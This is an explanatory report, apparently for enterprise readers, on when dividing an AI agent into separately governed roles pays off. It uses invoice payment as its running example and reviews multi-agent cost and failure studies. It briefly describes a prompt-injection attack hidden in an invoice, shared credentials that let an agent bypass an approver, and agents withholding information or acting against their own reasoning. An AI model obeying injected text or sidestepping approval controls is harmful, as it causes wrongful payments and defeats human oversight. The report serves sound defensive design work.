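# At What Scale Splitting an AI Agent into Separately Governed Roles Pays Off

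## What does it mean to split an agent into separately governed roles?

Splitting an AI agent into separately governed roles means dividing one job among them so that none can complete a sensitive action alone. One role might prepare a payment, another approve it and a third send the money. Companies have long organised their staff this way, a practice called separation of duties. Splitting an agent uses more computing power and time, and sometimes reduces accuracy, but it can stop mistakes that a single agent would have carried out. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the agent does and how much damage one wrong action can cause.

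### Agents, tools and permissions

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent runs the model in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, the software around it carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model then picks its next step. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) lists invoice processing among the uses of such agents, and distinguishes an agent from a workflow, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, which helps with an unusual invoice but also makes its behaviour harder to predict.

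A tool is a function that the model can ask the software to run, such as a database search or a bank transfer. A permission is what the systems behind the tool will allow. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read as opposed to permission to write. They call the entity that holds permissions a principal and treat it as the unit of accountability. An agent's tools and permissions do not always match. An agent may have a payment tool but no authority at the bank, so that every request fails. Another may have no payment tool but still be able to reach the bank through a general command line.

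When several agents share a job, one often acts as an orchestrator, which breaks the job into subtasks, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. Work passes from one role to the next in a handoff, usually a written summary, plan or file. Unless the receiving role also has permission to open the original documents, it has only the handoff to work from.

### One invoice, paid two ways

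Suppose a company receives a $45,000 consulting invoice, and a single agent reads it, looks up the supplier, compares the invoice with the purchase order and orders the transfer. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' mistakes to their causes, describes the checks in such a case. The supplier's record showed the supplier as approved and low-risk but carried a flag for procurement review. The purchase order showed the same amount as the invoice, so the agent accepted the match, although the order listed procurement's approval as pending. Since October 2024, company policy had required the procurement department to review any invoice above $25,000, but the agent's written procedure still applied the standard process to everything under $50,000. The procedure didn't include checking the flag, so the agent passed over it.

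No fraudster was involved, and every tool worked. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a test of whether office agents respect company rules, uses a similar situation. An accounts-payable supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice that the agent could look up has lowered it to 50,000. An agent that doesn't check the notice approves a payment that the supervisor had no authority to request.

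Now divide the invoice job into three roles.

| Role | Can read | Can write | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Invoices, supplier records, purchase orders | A payment proposal | Approve a proposal or reach the bank |
| Approve | The proposal, the same records, current payment policy | An approval or a refusal | Edit the proposal or reach the bank |
| Pay | Approved proposals | A transfer that matches the approval | Create or approve a proposal |

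Banks call the split between preparing and approving maker-checker. The approver here is a reviewer, a role that checks another role's output but cannot change it. An agent, a person or an ordinary program can hold any of the three roles. Paying needs no judgement once the payment is approved, so a program can do it.

Splitting the roles gives the approver a chance to notice the pending review on the $45,000 invoice if the preparer misses it. But an approver working from the same outdated procedure will make the same mistake, and one that reads only the preparer's summary may never learn that procurement has not signed. A policy gate, which is ordinary software that allows or refuses an action by fixed rules, could prevent this particular error more simply, without a second agent, by blocking every payment above $25,000 whose purchase order lacks procurement's approval. A second agent is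 more useful where the deciding facts are scattered or need interpretation, and a fixed rule cannot capture them.

### Three designs that use the same words

Product descriptions speak of "roles" for arrangements that differ a great deal in what they prevent.

In the simplest arrangement, one agent plays several parts. Its instructions tell it to prepare the payment, then to think as an approver, then to pay. The parts share one model, one conversation and one set of credentials. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's description of a system for running agents, calls such a part a persona and distinguishes it from the agent that adopts it. Each persona consists of three text files, containing instructions, a personality and lasting memories, and has no log of its own.

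Such a boundary is weak because it consists of text. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) points out that character descriptions and execution instructions both reach the model as natural language, so other text can override them. For example, a supplier could try to override the company's approval rule by hiding the words "approval already granted" in an invoice, an attack known as prompt injection. The paper puts the gate outside the model's context, where no wording can affect it. Asking a lone agent to recheck its work may still catch slips, but the agent keeps its bank credential.

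A more elaborate design uses several agents, each with its own instructions and conversation, that all log in through one account and so share the same permissions. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists invoice capture, invoice validation, payment proposal and payment execution as separate functions under an accounts-payable manager. This list divides the work but does not specify whether the function that validates an invoice could also pay it. If all the functions do share an account, the approver's refusal cannot stop a payment, because the preparing agent can call the payment tool itself. The bank's records will also show the same name whichever agent made the payment.

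Separately governed roles each have their own identity, permissions and log, and the holder of one role cannot change or exercise the permissions of another. In L3M, for example, each agent has a grant, a record of what it may do, which the agent can never write. Only the surrounding software writes the agent's log. An agent may issue grants to agents it creates, within the limits of its own grant, but never to itself. Eisenach and colleagues describe the underlying rule as a separation between authoring an effect and authorising it. One model proposes a risky action, and another model, which has no tools, judges it. They apply the same idea to data, so a process that can read private files is not allowed to send them out.

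Of these designs, only separately governed roles provide a separation of duties. The test is whether the money can still leave when the approver withholds consent. It can if one agent is divided into several parts, or if several agents share one account. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a measurement. The roles a product names need not match the authority its agents hold.

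### From the ledger to the access list

The principle comes from bookkeeping. A clerk who both holds the cash and keeps the ledger can take money and adjust the entries to hide it. If one clerk holds the cash and another keeps the ledger, the cash won't match the ledger after a theft unless both clerks take part. The same division catches honest mistakes, since one clerk's miscount will differ from the other's figure.

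Saltzer and Schroeder described computing's version of this idea in 1975 and called it separation of privilege. They wrote that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs only one. They credited the observation to R. Needham, who had made it two years earlier, and gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. The keys can be given to different programs, organisations or individuals, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock.

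Saltzer and Schroeder also describe least privilege, the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. People often confuse it with separation of privilege. Taking the bank credential away from an agent that only reads invoices is an example of least privilege, while requiring two parties for one transfer is an example of separation of privilege. A company can use either principle without the other, and the three invoice roles use both.

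Their argument assumes that one deception will not fool both keyholders, an assumption that is weaker for AI agents. Two clerks with different habits seldom misread a forged invoice in the same way, but two copies of one model may well do so. Reid and colleagues call this failure "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share vulnerabilities to the same inputs. Separate permissions don't remove those vulnerabilities, so two roles can be fully separated in the documentation and access settings and still give identical opinions.

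David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the bookkeeping rule into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security mainly guards against disclosure, while businesses worry more about fraud and error in their records. They took two devices from accounting practice, separation of duty and the well-formed transaction. A well-formed transaction lets users change data only through set procedures that keep the data consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping requires a balancing entry.

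Clark and Wilson used the example of a purchase, split into authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice and authorising payment. Someone who can do all of these can pay a fictitious company for goods that never come, and the books will still balance. They also applied the rule to software, so that whoever certifies a procedure as sound may not also run it. That would forbid an invoice agent to edit the approval rules it works under. The National Bureau of Standards, which later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), co-sponsored a workshop on the paper that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

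The current official wording of separation of duties in the United States is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards also known as SP 800-53. NIST left AC-5 unchanged when it updated the catalogue in August 2025. The control requires an organisation to identify and document which individuals' duties need separating, and to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". The second requirement rules out a separation that exists only in job descriptions or, by extension, in prompts. NIST explains that the control is meant to reduce the risk that someone can act maliciously without colluding with others. It adds that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit function.

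How far AC-5 covers software is less clear. The control itself refers to individuals, and its commentary refers to "individuals or roles". The next control, AC-6 on least privilege, expressly includes processes that act on behalf of users, which fairly describes an AI agent. Under the catalogue, a company should therefore limit an agent's permissions, but it must decide for itself whether two agents count as two parties. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project (renamed after an executive order changed the government's term for AI) proposes more specific guidelines, with separate ones for single-agent and multi-agent systems. As of October 20, 2026, the only outline on the project's page dealt with predictive AI.

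### What counts as scale

The scale of an agent's work has several measurable parts. Two of them are the number of actions per period, such as payments per month, and the loss that a wrong action causes, including the labour of correcting it. An agent that files 50,000 emails a month and an agent that sends 40 transfers of $200,000 both operate at large scale, but they need different safeguards.

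The loss from a mistake depends partly on whether it can be undone. A mistaken draft wastes a few minutes if someone deletes it the next morning, while a transfer to a fraudster may never be recovered. L3M sorts actions largely on this basis. Its agents act without review if the system can undo the result, as with a file edit, or if a permission has already limited the action's reach. Other actions go to a reviewer. A split that covers only the irreversible steps has less overhead because it has far fewer actions to check.

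The last part is reach, meaning how many tools the agent has and how broad their permissions are. These need separate measures because one tool that runs any command on a company's server can do more harm than twenty that each read a single table. Reach also determines how bad the worst case is, since an agent that can alter supplier records as well as pay invoices can redirect every later payment to the wrong account.

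The number of agents is a poor measure of how well roles are separated. Chen and colleagues distinguish adding an agent whose consent an action requires from adding one that can perform the same action independently. If five agents can each pay invoices, any of them can make a wrong payment alone. An agent that prepares payments and a human who approves them form a real separation, even though there is only one agent. The number of agents can also change during a task, since an orchestrator can create and dismiss them.

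### The costs and gains to weigh

Some drawbacks of a split recur with every action. Each role has to read the invoice and the records, which takes more computation than a single agent would need for the same task. This extra computation is the coordination overhead. The payment also has to wait for the approver, and a handoff may drop a detail that mattered. Even in a month without invoices, someone must set up and maintain the identities, permissions and logs.

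Another drawback is the false refusal, in which a reviewer or policy gate blocks a legitimate action. Zhao and Lin test for this by pairing each forbidden request with a similar one that is permitted. In the permitted version of the 86,400 payment, the notice that lowers the limit has not yet taken effect, so the payment should be approved. If a reviewer blocks it, the supplier has to wait for its money until somebody resolves the matter. A reviewer that refused everything would prevent every wrong payment but be useless, so counting stopped errors is not enough to judge the value of a split.

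The main benefit of splitting an agent is that a reviewer can stop a wrong action before it causes the company a loss. Separate permissions also limit the damage when a role is deceived. If a forged invoice fools the role that prepares payments, that role can submit a bad proposal but cannot transfer the money. Separate logs let the company find out afterwards which role failed. However, Reid and colleagues caution that every multi-agent system keeps the failure modes of single agents and adds others that arise from their interaction.

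The break-even volume is the number of actions per period at which the prevented losses equal the full cost of the split. No such volume exists if a check costs more on average than the loss it prevents, because each further action then adds to the deficit.

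## What does dividing the work among several agents cost?

Splitting an agent into separately governed roles divides both the work and the authority to act. Most published measurements cover only the division of work. Researchers compare one agent doing a task alone with several agents that share the task and have much the same tools and access. The results show how much overhead the extra communication adds.

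### Five ways to organise the agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a broad comparison of this kind. The revised version covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one way of organising the agents and one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). The six benchmarks involve financial analysis, web research, office work, crafting items in Minecraft, repairing software and using a command line.

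The study compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs. In the independent design, three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the discussion design, three agents challenge each other's answers for three rounds. In the orchestrator design, one agent directs three others for up to five rounds. The hybrid design adds some direct messages between those three.

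| Design | Turns per task | Coordination overhead | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Discussion | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

Overhead here means the number of extra turns, where a turn is one cycle in which a model reasons and responds. An orchestrator took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent and solved about the same share of tasks. Adding only a reviewer requires far fewer extra turns, because the reviewer reads a finished proposal and takes no part in the earlier steps.

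For a fair comparison, Kim and colleagues gave every design the same reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). Agents that share a budget each have fewer tokens to reason with than one agent alone. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from the budget, and a company that allowed more tokens might lose less accuracy. The equal budgets can't have covered every token, though. The orchestrator design solved only about a third as many tasks per 1,000 tokens as the single agent did, which would be impossible if both had used the same total.

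### Researching a merger and crafting a wall

The similar averages hide very large differences between tasks.

| Benchmark | One agent solves | Change with an orchestrator | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | Orchestrator, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | Discussion, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
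| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | Discussion, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Command line | 34.4% | −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% | Orchestrator, −19.2% |
| Minecraft crafting | 56.8% | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Changes are given as percentages of the single agent's score. On the crafting tasks, which test planning in a fixed sequence, success fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 17.0% with independent agents, a drop of 70.0%. Across all benchmarks and multi-agent designs, the mean change was −0.3%, with a 95% interval from −58.7% to +77.2%, so the mean is a poor predictor of the change on any particular task.

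Kim and colleagues looked for the reason in the traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. In one task, a single agent had to craft a wall from diorite, a kind of stone. It looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. In the orchestrator design, one agent handled the recipe, a second the inventory and a third the crafting. But looking up the recipe took a single instant request, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. Messages between the agents used up budget that the crafting needed.

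In the finance trace, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and then followed one lead after another until the seventh turn, without researching the merger broadly enough. With an orchestrator, three agents worked at the same time, one on regulation and news, another on the filings and a third on the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. The division was productive because each question could be answered independently of the others.

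Paying a single invoice is closer to the crafting task, because the approver can't start until the preparer finishes, and the payer has to wait for the approver. Investigating a new supplier is more like the merger research, since one agent can search court records while another reads the supplier's accounts. Dividing an investigation should therefore make it more accurate, but the main benefit of dividing a routine payment is likely to be the control itself.

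### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They derived it from a regression, an equation that estimates the success rate from features of the model, the task and the design. Two of its terms describe the effect of adding agents. One is a direct effect, with a coefficient of 0.040. The other has a coefficient of −0.236 and makes the benefit of extra agents shrink as the single agent's success rate, P, rises. If P is measured in standard deviations from its average, the effect of more agents is proportional to

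0.040 − 0.236 × P

This expression is zero when P is 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.170. Kim and colleagues convert that value to a success rate of about 45%. That looks slightly low, because a positive P should correspond to an above-average success rate, and the single agents in the study averaged 46.6%.

A bigger problem is that the first coefficient is not statistically significant. Its p-value is 0.487, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Using the two ends of that interval in the formula, with the other coefficient unchanged, gives thresholds of 0.31 standard deviations below the average and 0.66 above it, so the data are compatible with a wide range of thresholds.

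The evidence for the second coefficient is stronger, with a p-value of 0.004, but it weakens under the study's own checks. The p-value rises to 0.105 after an adjustment for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, and to 0.084 after a correction for testing 19 coefficients at once. The paper still calls the saturation effect its most robust finding, but the p-values it cites in support, 0.004 and 0.018, belong to a different term, the single agent's success rate alone. That term's coefficient is positive, which mainly means that systems score higher on tasks that one agent already does well.

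The same adjustment also weakens the study's finding that adding agents has greater drawbacks on tasks with many tools, raising its p-value from 0.002 to 0.205. This pattern would matter for an agent with many tools, but six benchmarks are too few to establish it.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, drawn from software repair and command-line tasks, and report that it held in 94% of them. That figure matches the 15 of 16 that are correct if a prediction counts as a success whenever the best of the four multi-agent designs falls on the predicted side of the single-agent score. The exception is GPT-5 on software repair, where it solved 65% of the tasks alone and 70% in the discussion design, a difference of one task. The test is lenient because each score rests on only 20 tasks, and the best of four noisy scores will often beat a low single-agent score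 by luck.

The office benchmark is a clearer exception. One agent solved 62.9% of its tasks, well above the threshold, and discussion raised the figure to 66.4%. Kim and colleagues recommend the discussion design for tasks of this kind. The rule can also fail below the threshold. GPT-5 mini solved 30% of the command-line tasks alone and only 15% with an orchestrator.

Other researchers' results depart from the 45% rule in both directions. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published multi-agent workflows with a single agent on a shared test system called BenchAgent. One workflow, EvoAgent, improved on a single agent that already answered 76.65% of the questions correctly. In another test, which used the model Qwen3-32B on a set of research tasks called GAIA, the single agent solved only 30.91%, and all six workflows did worse. Fu and colleagues ran the GAIA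 test only once and did not give each workflow an equal token budget, so the two studies are not strictly comparable. Still, a company would do better to try both designs on its own tasks than to rely on the 45% threshold.

Another limit is the age of the models, all of which are weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Kim and colleagues fitted their equation to nine models: GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. They then tested three newer models, but only on the web-research benchmark. The best multi-agent design raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The models that did worse alone gained more, which fits the idea of saturation. The equation correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations held back from the original data,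 but for each of the three newer models it predicted the hybrid, which was never the best.

### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. The first figure can't mean that independent agents fail 17.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, because the single agent already failed 53.4% of them. Even a system that failed every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures.

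The two figures estimate, from the tokens in the trace, how much extra work coordination failures cause. If one agent misreads another's message, the group may repeat several steps and exchange many more messages, yet the task can fail only once. The task-level measure divides the multi-agent system's failure rate by the single agent's, and Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the first table give 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for the orchestrator design.

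The task-level figure is the relevant one for a break-even calculation, because a company loses money on wrong payments. The trace-level figure matters at most for the computing bill, and is a poor guide even to that. Once the regression accounts for the other features, the trace-level figure has no significant relation to success (p = 0.658).

The orchestrator did reduce some kinds of error, such as failures to use a fact established earlier in the task, which fell from a baseline of 15.8–25.2% to 8.3%. More elaborate coordination also introduced errors, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what, at a rate of 1.8% with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid design.

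### Larger groups

Turns increase faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where T is the number of turns and n the number of agents. It gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Those values are extrapolations from the averages of a few small designs. In a separate experiment with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven, and the discussion design peaked earlier with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a group grows beyond three or four.

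Far larger groups can succeed when the budget isn't fixed and a computer can check the result. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A program could verify the finished proof, so failed attempts only wasted computing power, and one success among thousands was enough. In accounts payable, no program can prove that an invoice is genuine, and a single wrong transfer is a loss however many others are correct.

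### One agent playing every part

When all the agents run on the same model, a single agent may be able to play each role in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven benchmarks, mainly with the small model GPT-4o-mini. At each step, the software added the next role's instructions to the end of a single ongoing conversation, and the model responded in that role. The single agent performed about as well as the separate agents and cost less.

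The saving comes from a cache. A language model has to process all its input before it can add anything, but it can store the intermediate results and reuse them if the next request begins with the same text. Separate agents without a shared cache process the full text at each step, while a single agent processes only what is new. Suppose three roles need the same 6,000-token invoice file, and each adds 500 tokens for the next role to read. Separate agents would process 6,000, then 6,500, then 7,000 tokens, or 19,500 in total. A single agent would process 6,000, then 500, then 500, or 7,000 in total. Both totals exclude the computation needed to write the added text.

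Xu and colleagues prove that the single-agent and multi-agent arrangements produce the same results with the same probabilities if three conditions hold. The tools must respond identically to identical requests. The choice of the next role must depend only on the visible conversation and the tools' results. The model must choose its words by a fixed rule or with the same random numbers in both cases. They also assume that, at each step, the single agent sees the same text the separate agent would have seen.

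That last assumption is a problem for separately governed roles. The working version of the single agent keeps the whole conversation, so when it plays the approver it has already read the preparer's reasoning, along with any instruction that a fraudster hid in the invoice. It also holds every tool that any role needs, including the one that connects to the bank. The simulation keeps the workflow but removes any separation of permissions, because one agent plays every role.

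The result still helps a company estimate what it pays to keep the roles apart. If one agent can do the job as accurately as three, that amount is roughly the difference in cost between the two. Using a different model for the approver, to reduce the risk that both roles make the same mistake, raises that amount because two models cannot share a cache.

Prompt caching may provide some of the saving even if the roles stay separate. Ray (2026), in *Agent Capsules*, notes that Anthropic discounts the cached part of a prompt by 90%. Roles that use the same model could get such a discount if their prompts begin with the same invoice file, and each role could keep its own permissions.

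Ray's experiments also show that merging can go too far. Xu and colleagues still call the model once for each role, whereas Ray's software can combine several roles into one call. Claude Haiku stopped using its tools in these merged calls. For a group of code-review agents running on Claude Sonnet, an AI judge rated the merged version's quality at 0.313 out of 1. The score rose to 0.724 when the software could move back towards separate calls. Sonnet was most dependable when each role had its own call and received the earlier outputs, which is close to what Xu and colleagues did.

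### What the extra tokens buy

Fu and colleagues compared workflows on accuracy and computing cost, using GPT-4.1 for all of them. They ran each workflow three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, covering mathematics, reading, programming and following instructions.

| Workflow | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | 23,713 |
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 30,037 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 103,023 |
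| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' instructions as it goes, beat the single agent overall. It used about 6,300 more tokens per task and answered about three more tasks per hundred correctly, or about 207,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. That could be well worth it for a task where a mistake costs $1,000, but far too much for sorting emails. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and was less accurate.

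The last three workflows used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, so dividing the work does not always increase computation, but they also lost seven to nine percentage points of accuracy. A company that tracked only its computing bill could easily mistake such a workflow for a saving.

Each workflow also did well on some tasks and badly on others. ChatEval scored 85.33% on following instructions, compared with 63.08% for the single agent, but only 4.44% on competition mathematics, where the single agent scored 48.89%. On simpler arithmetic, Fu and colleagues found that ChatEval's final output replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one 36 times among 371 problems in one run, and corrected a wrong one only 6 times. In at least one case, the agents' messages still contained the right answer but the final output did not, an example of how handoffs lose information.

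With GPT-4.1, the systems ranked differently on the GAIA research tasks. Jarvis solved 46.67% of them, against 37.58% for the single agent, and used fewer tokens. A workflow built with Anthropic's Claude Code software, also running on GPT-4.1, reached 66.67% with about a ninth of the single agent's tokens. Its software and execution limits were different, so the number of agents may not explain the improvement. The size of the gap suggests that the software around a model can matter more than how many agents share the job.

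Code review seems suited to being divided among agents, because security, speed and readability call for different expertise. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) tested this in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, using GPT-4o-mini on 328 changes to Java programs. One of their systems, Hydra Reviewer, has 18 agents that each examine one aspect of quality. Each agent drafts a comment, checks that it fits the agent's topic and cleans it up, and a final step merges the results. The single agent used for comparison received all 18 sets of instructions in one prompt.

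Hydra Reviewer used 47,222 tokens per review, about 29 times the single agent's 1,610. AI judges rated 48.6% of Hydra Reviewer's comments as fully accurate, compared with 55.8% of the single agent's, and rated the single agent's comments as clearer, more concise and more relevant. When another program revised the code in response to the comments, the versions based on Hydra Reviewer's comments had significantly more problems in 15 of the 18 aspects.

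Li and colleagues also compared two systems whose agents could call tools, such as a program that detects likely defects. The multi-agent system used 35,031 tokens per review and the single agent used 3,667. This time the multi-agent system was fully accurate more often, in 74.9% of cases against 63.6%, but 79.6% of its comments asked for a useful change, against 97.8% for the single agent. Each agent in the multi-agent system had one of the specialised tools, while the single agent had them all. This resembles the narrower access of a separately governed role, and Li and colleagues suggest that it may have hindered work that needed several tools together.

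The results depend mostly on AI judges' assessments and on a model that was already old when the study appeared. A stronger model might use the extra agents better or need them even less. The difference in token use is harder to dismiss, because most of it comes from having many agents read the same code.

### How long the user waits

The delay depends on whether the agents work in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, their times add up, so if a preparer and an approver take four seconds each, a payment takes at least eight. But the preparer can start on the next invoice while the approver examines the first, so the split delays each payment without necessarily reducing the number a company can make in a day.

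When agents work in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one. If each of three agents has a 5% chance of taking more than ten seconds, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that at least one will is about 14%. Occasional slow responses therefore delay a group more often than a single agent, even if the typical response is fast.

Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale*, measured how long a university tutoring system waits for the slowest of its parallel agents. Three agents respond to a student's question at the same time, looking at the lecture video, the student's code and the aims of the lesson, and a fourth combines their answers. All four run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers replayed about 100 real questions with between 1 and 50 simultaneous users. With ten users, this wait added 27% to 37% to the time a typical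 agent took.

Heavier use made delays much longer on Google's standard service, where customers share computing capacity. The median response took 4.1 seconds with one user. With 40 users, the median was 9.3 seconds, and one response in twenty took 14.1 seconds or more. A priority service at 1.8 times the price kept the median at 4.0 seconds or less with up to 50 users. Reserved capacity was the fastest option for a few users, at 2.8 seconds for one, but it filled up at around 20 users and slowed to 8.2 seconds at 50. A company that runs several agents per request may therefore have to pay for better service as well as for more tokens.

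*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) directly compared several agents with one on 120 questions about medical check-ups, each of which asked for several things at once. Running an average of 2.33 specialist agents in parallel took 1.31 times as long as running one and cost 2.02 times as much. The main AI judge's score rose from 1.695 to 1.797 out of 2, while the rate of critical failures hardly changed, at 13.3% compared with 15.0%. The single agent was a weak baseline because the system let it act as only one specialist per question, which left parts of most questions unanswered. Kim, Lee and Cheon work for the company that built the system.

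Several agents can be faster than one. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator with specialised helpers averaged 7.9 seconds per question, while a single agent using the same small model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 21.8 seconds. Before each new step, the single agent reread its entire history, including the full output of every tool, while the orchestrator read only a short record of what its helpers had done. On GAIA, which requires many tool calls, the orchestrator took 9.5 seconds and the single agent 49.9, although the single agent solved slightly more of the tasks, 15.2% against 12.7%. When both systems were allowed to reason at length before acting, the orchestrator solved more, 23.0% against 21.8%, and was still much faster. The two systems differed in both memory and division of work, so a single agent that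 kept equally short notes might have been just as quick.

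## What is lost when one role hands work to another?

A short record of earlier work, like the one that sped up Żywot and colleagues' orchestrator, can omit something a later role needs. The risk is greatest for a separately governed role without permission to open the original documents.

### Fourteen ways to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into fourteen modes. Later studies often start from this classification, known as MAST. Its latest version draws on 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Six experts first read 150 of the traces and grouped the failures they found. They reached a kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled traces on a larger scale, so most of the counts depend on how it applied the definitions.

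| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Ignoring the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier conversation | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
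| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking the result (24%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, was told to write a version of the word game Wordle without a fixed list of words but used one anyway, which is an example of poor system design. In an example of misalignment, one agent had information on what kind of username a phone app required but didn't pass it to its supervising agent. The supervisor didn't request it, and their attempts to log in kept failing. One checking failure was a chess program that passed ChatDev's superficial checks but still had bugs, because no agent had tested it against the rules of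 chess.

The labels that describe a lost message (withheld information, ignored input and lost conversation) together account for less than 6% of the failures. But these labels can miss a handoff in which the information arrives but no longer has any effect, which is a serious risk when one role's finding is supposed to restrain another.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. A redesigned workflow, which sent work back until a senior agent accepted it, raised the rate to 40.6%. Those percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so the larger gain would be five programs, and ChatDev still failed most of the tasks.

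The models date from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, so the shares are a better record of past agents than a guide to current ones. Cemri and colleagues measured the overall failure rates, from 41% to 87%, on benchmarks, although *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites them as rates "in production". That paper's own experiment, on 100 prediction-market questions, illustrates the checking failures. In its forecasting pipeline, the later stages committed to a confident figure without checking the evidence that earlier stages had passed on.

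*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how one agent's mistake becomes the whole group's in multi-round debates. MAST records which failures occur, but not this process. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks and built a taxonomy from the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Its six categories cover reasoning, deliberation, consensus, recovery from errors, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. A single debate can have failures in several categories.

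Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%. The first figure means little by itself, because a debate that ends wrongly has almost by definition failed to recover from some mistake. Compared with 500 successful debates, the failed ones differed mainly in what happened after a mistake. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group, and errors with tools or evidence were about equally common in both, but premature agreement appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones.

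A minority of agents that started with the right answer persuaded the group in 5.8% of debates and failed to in 13.5%. A separately governed approver has an advantage because it can withhold consent without persuading anyone, but it has to know there is a reason to refuse. Debates are a poor test of whether it would know, because the agents see one another's answers directly. Pitre and colleagues also caution that their taxonomy doesn't fully cover work that agents pass on through files, tools or stored memory.

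### A missing approval becomes a formality

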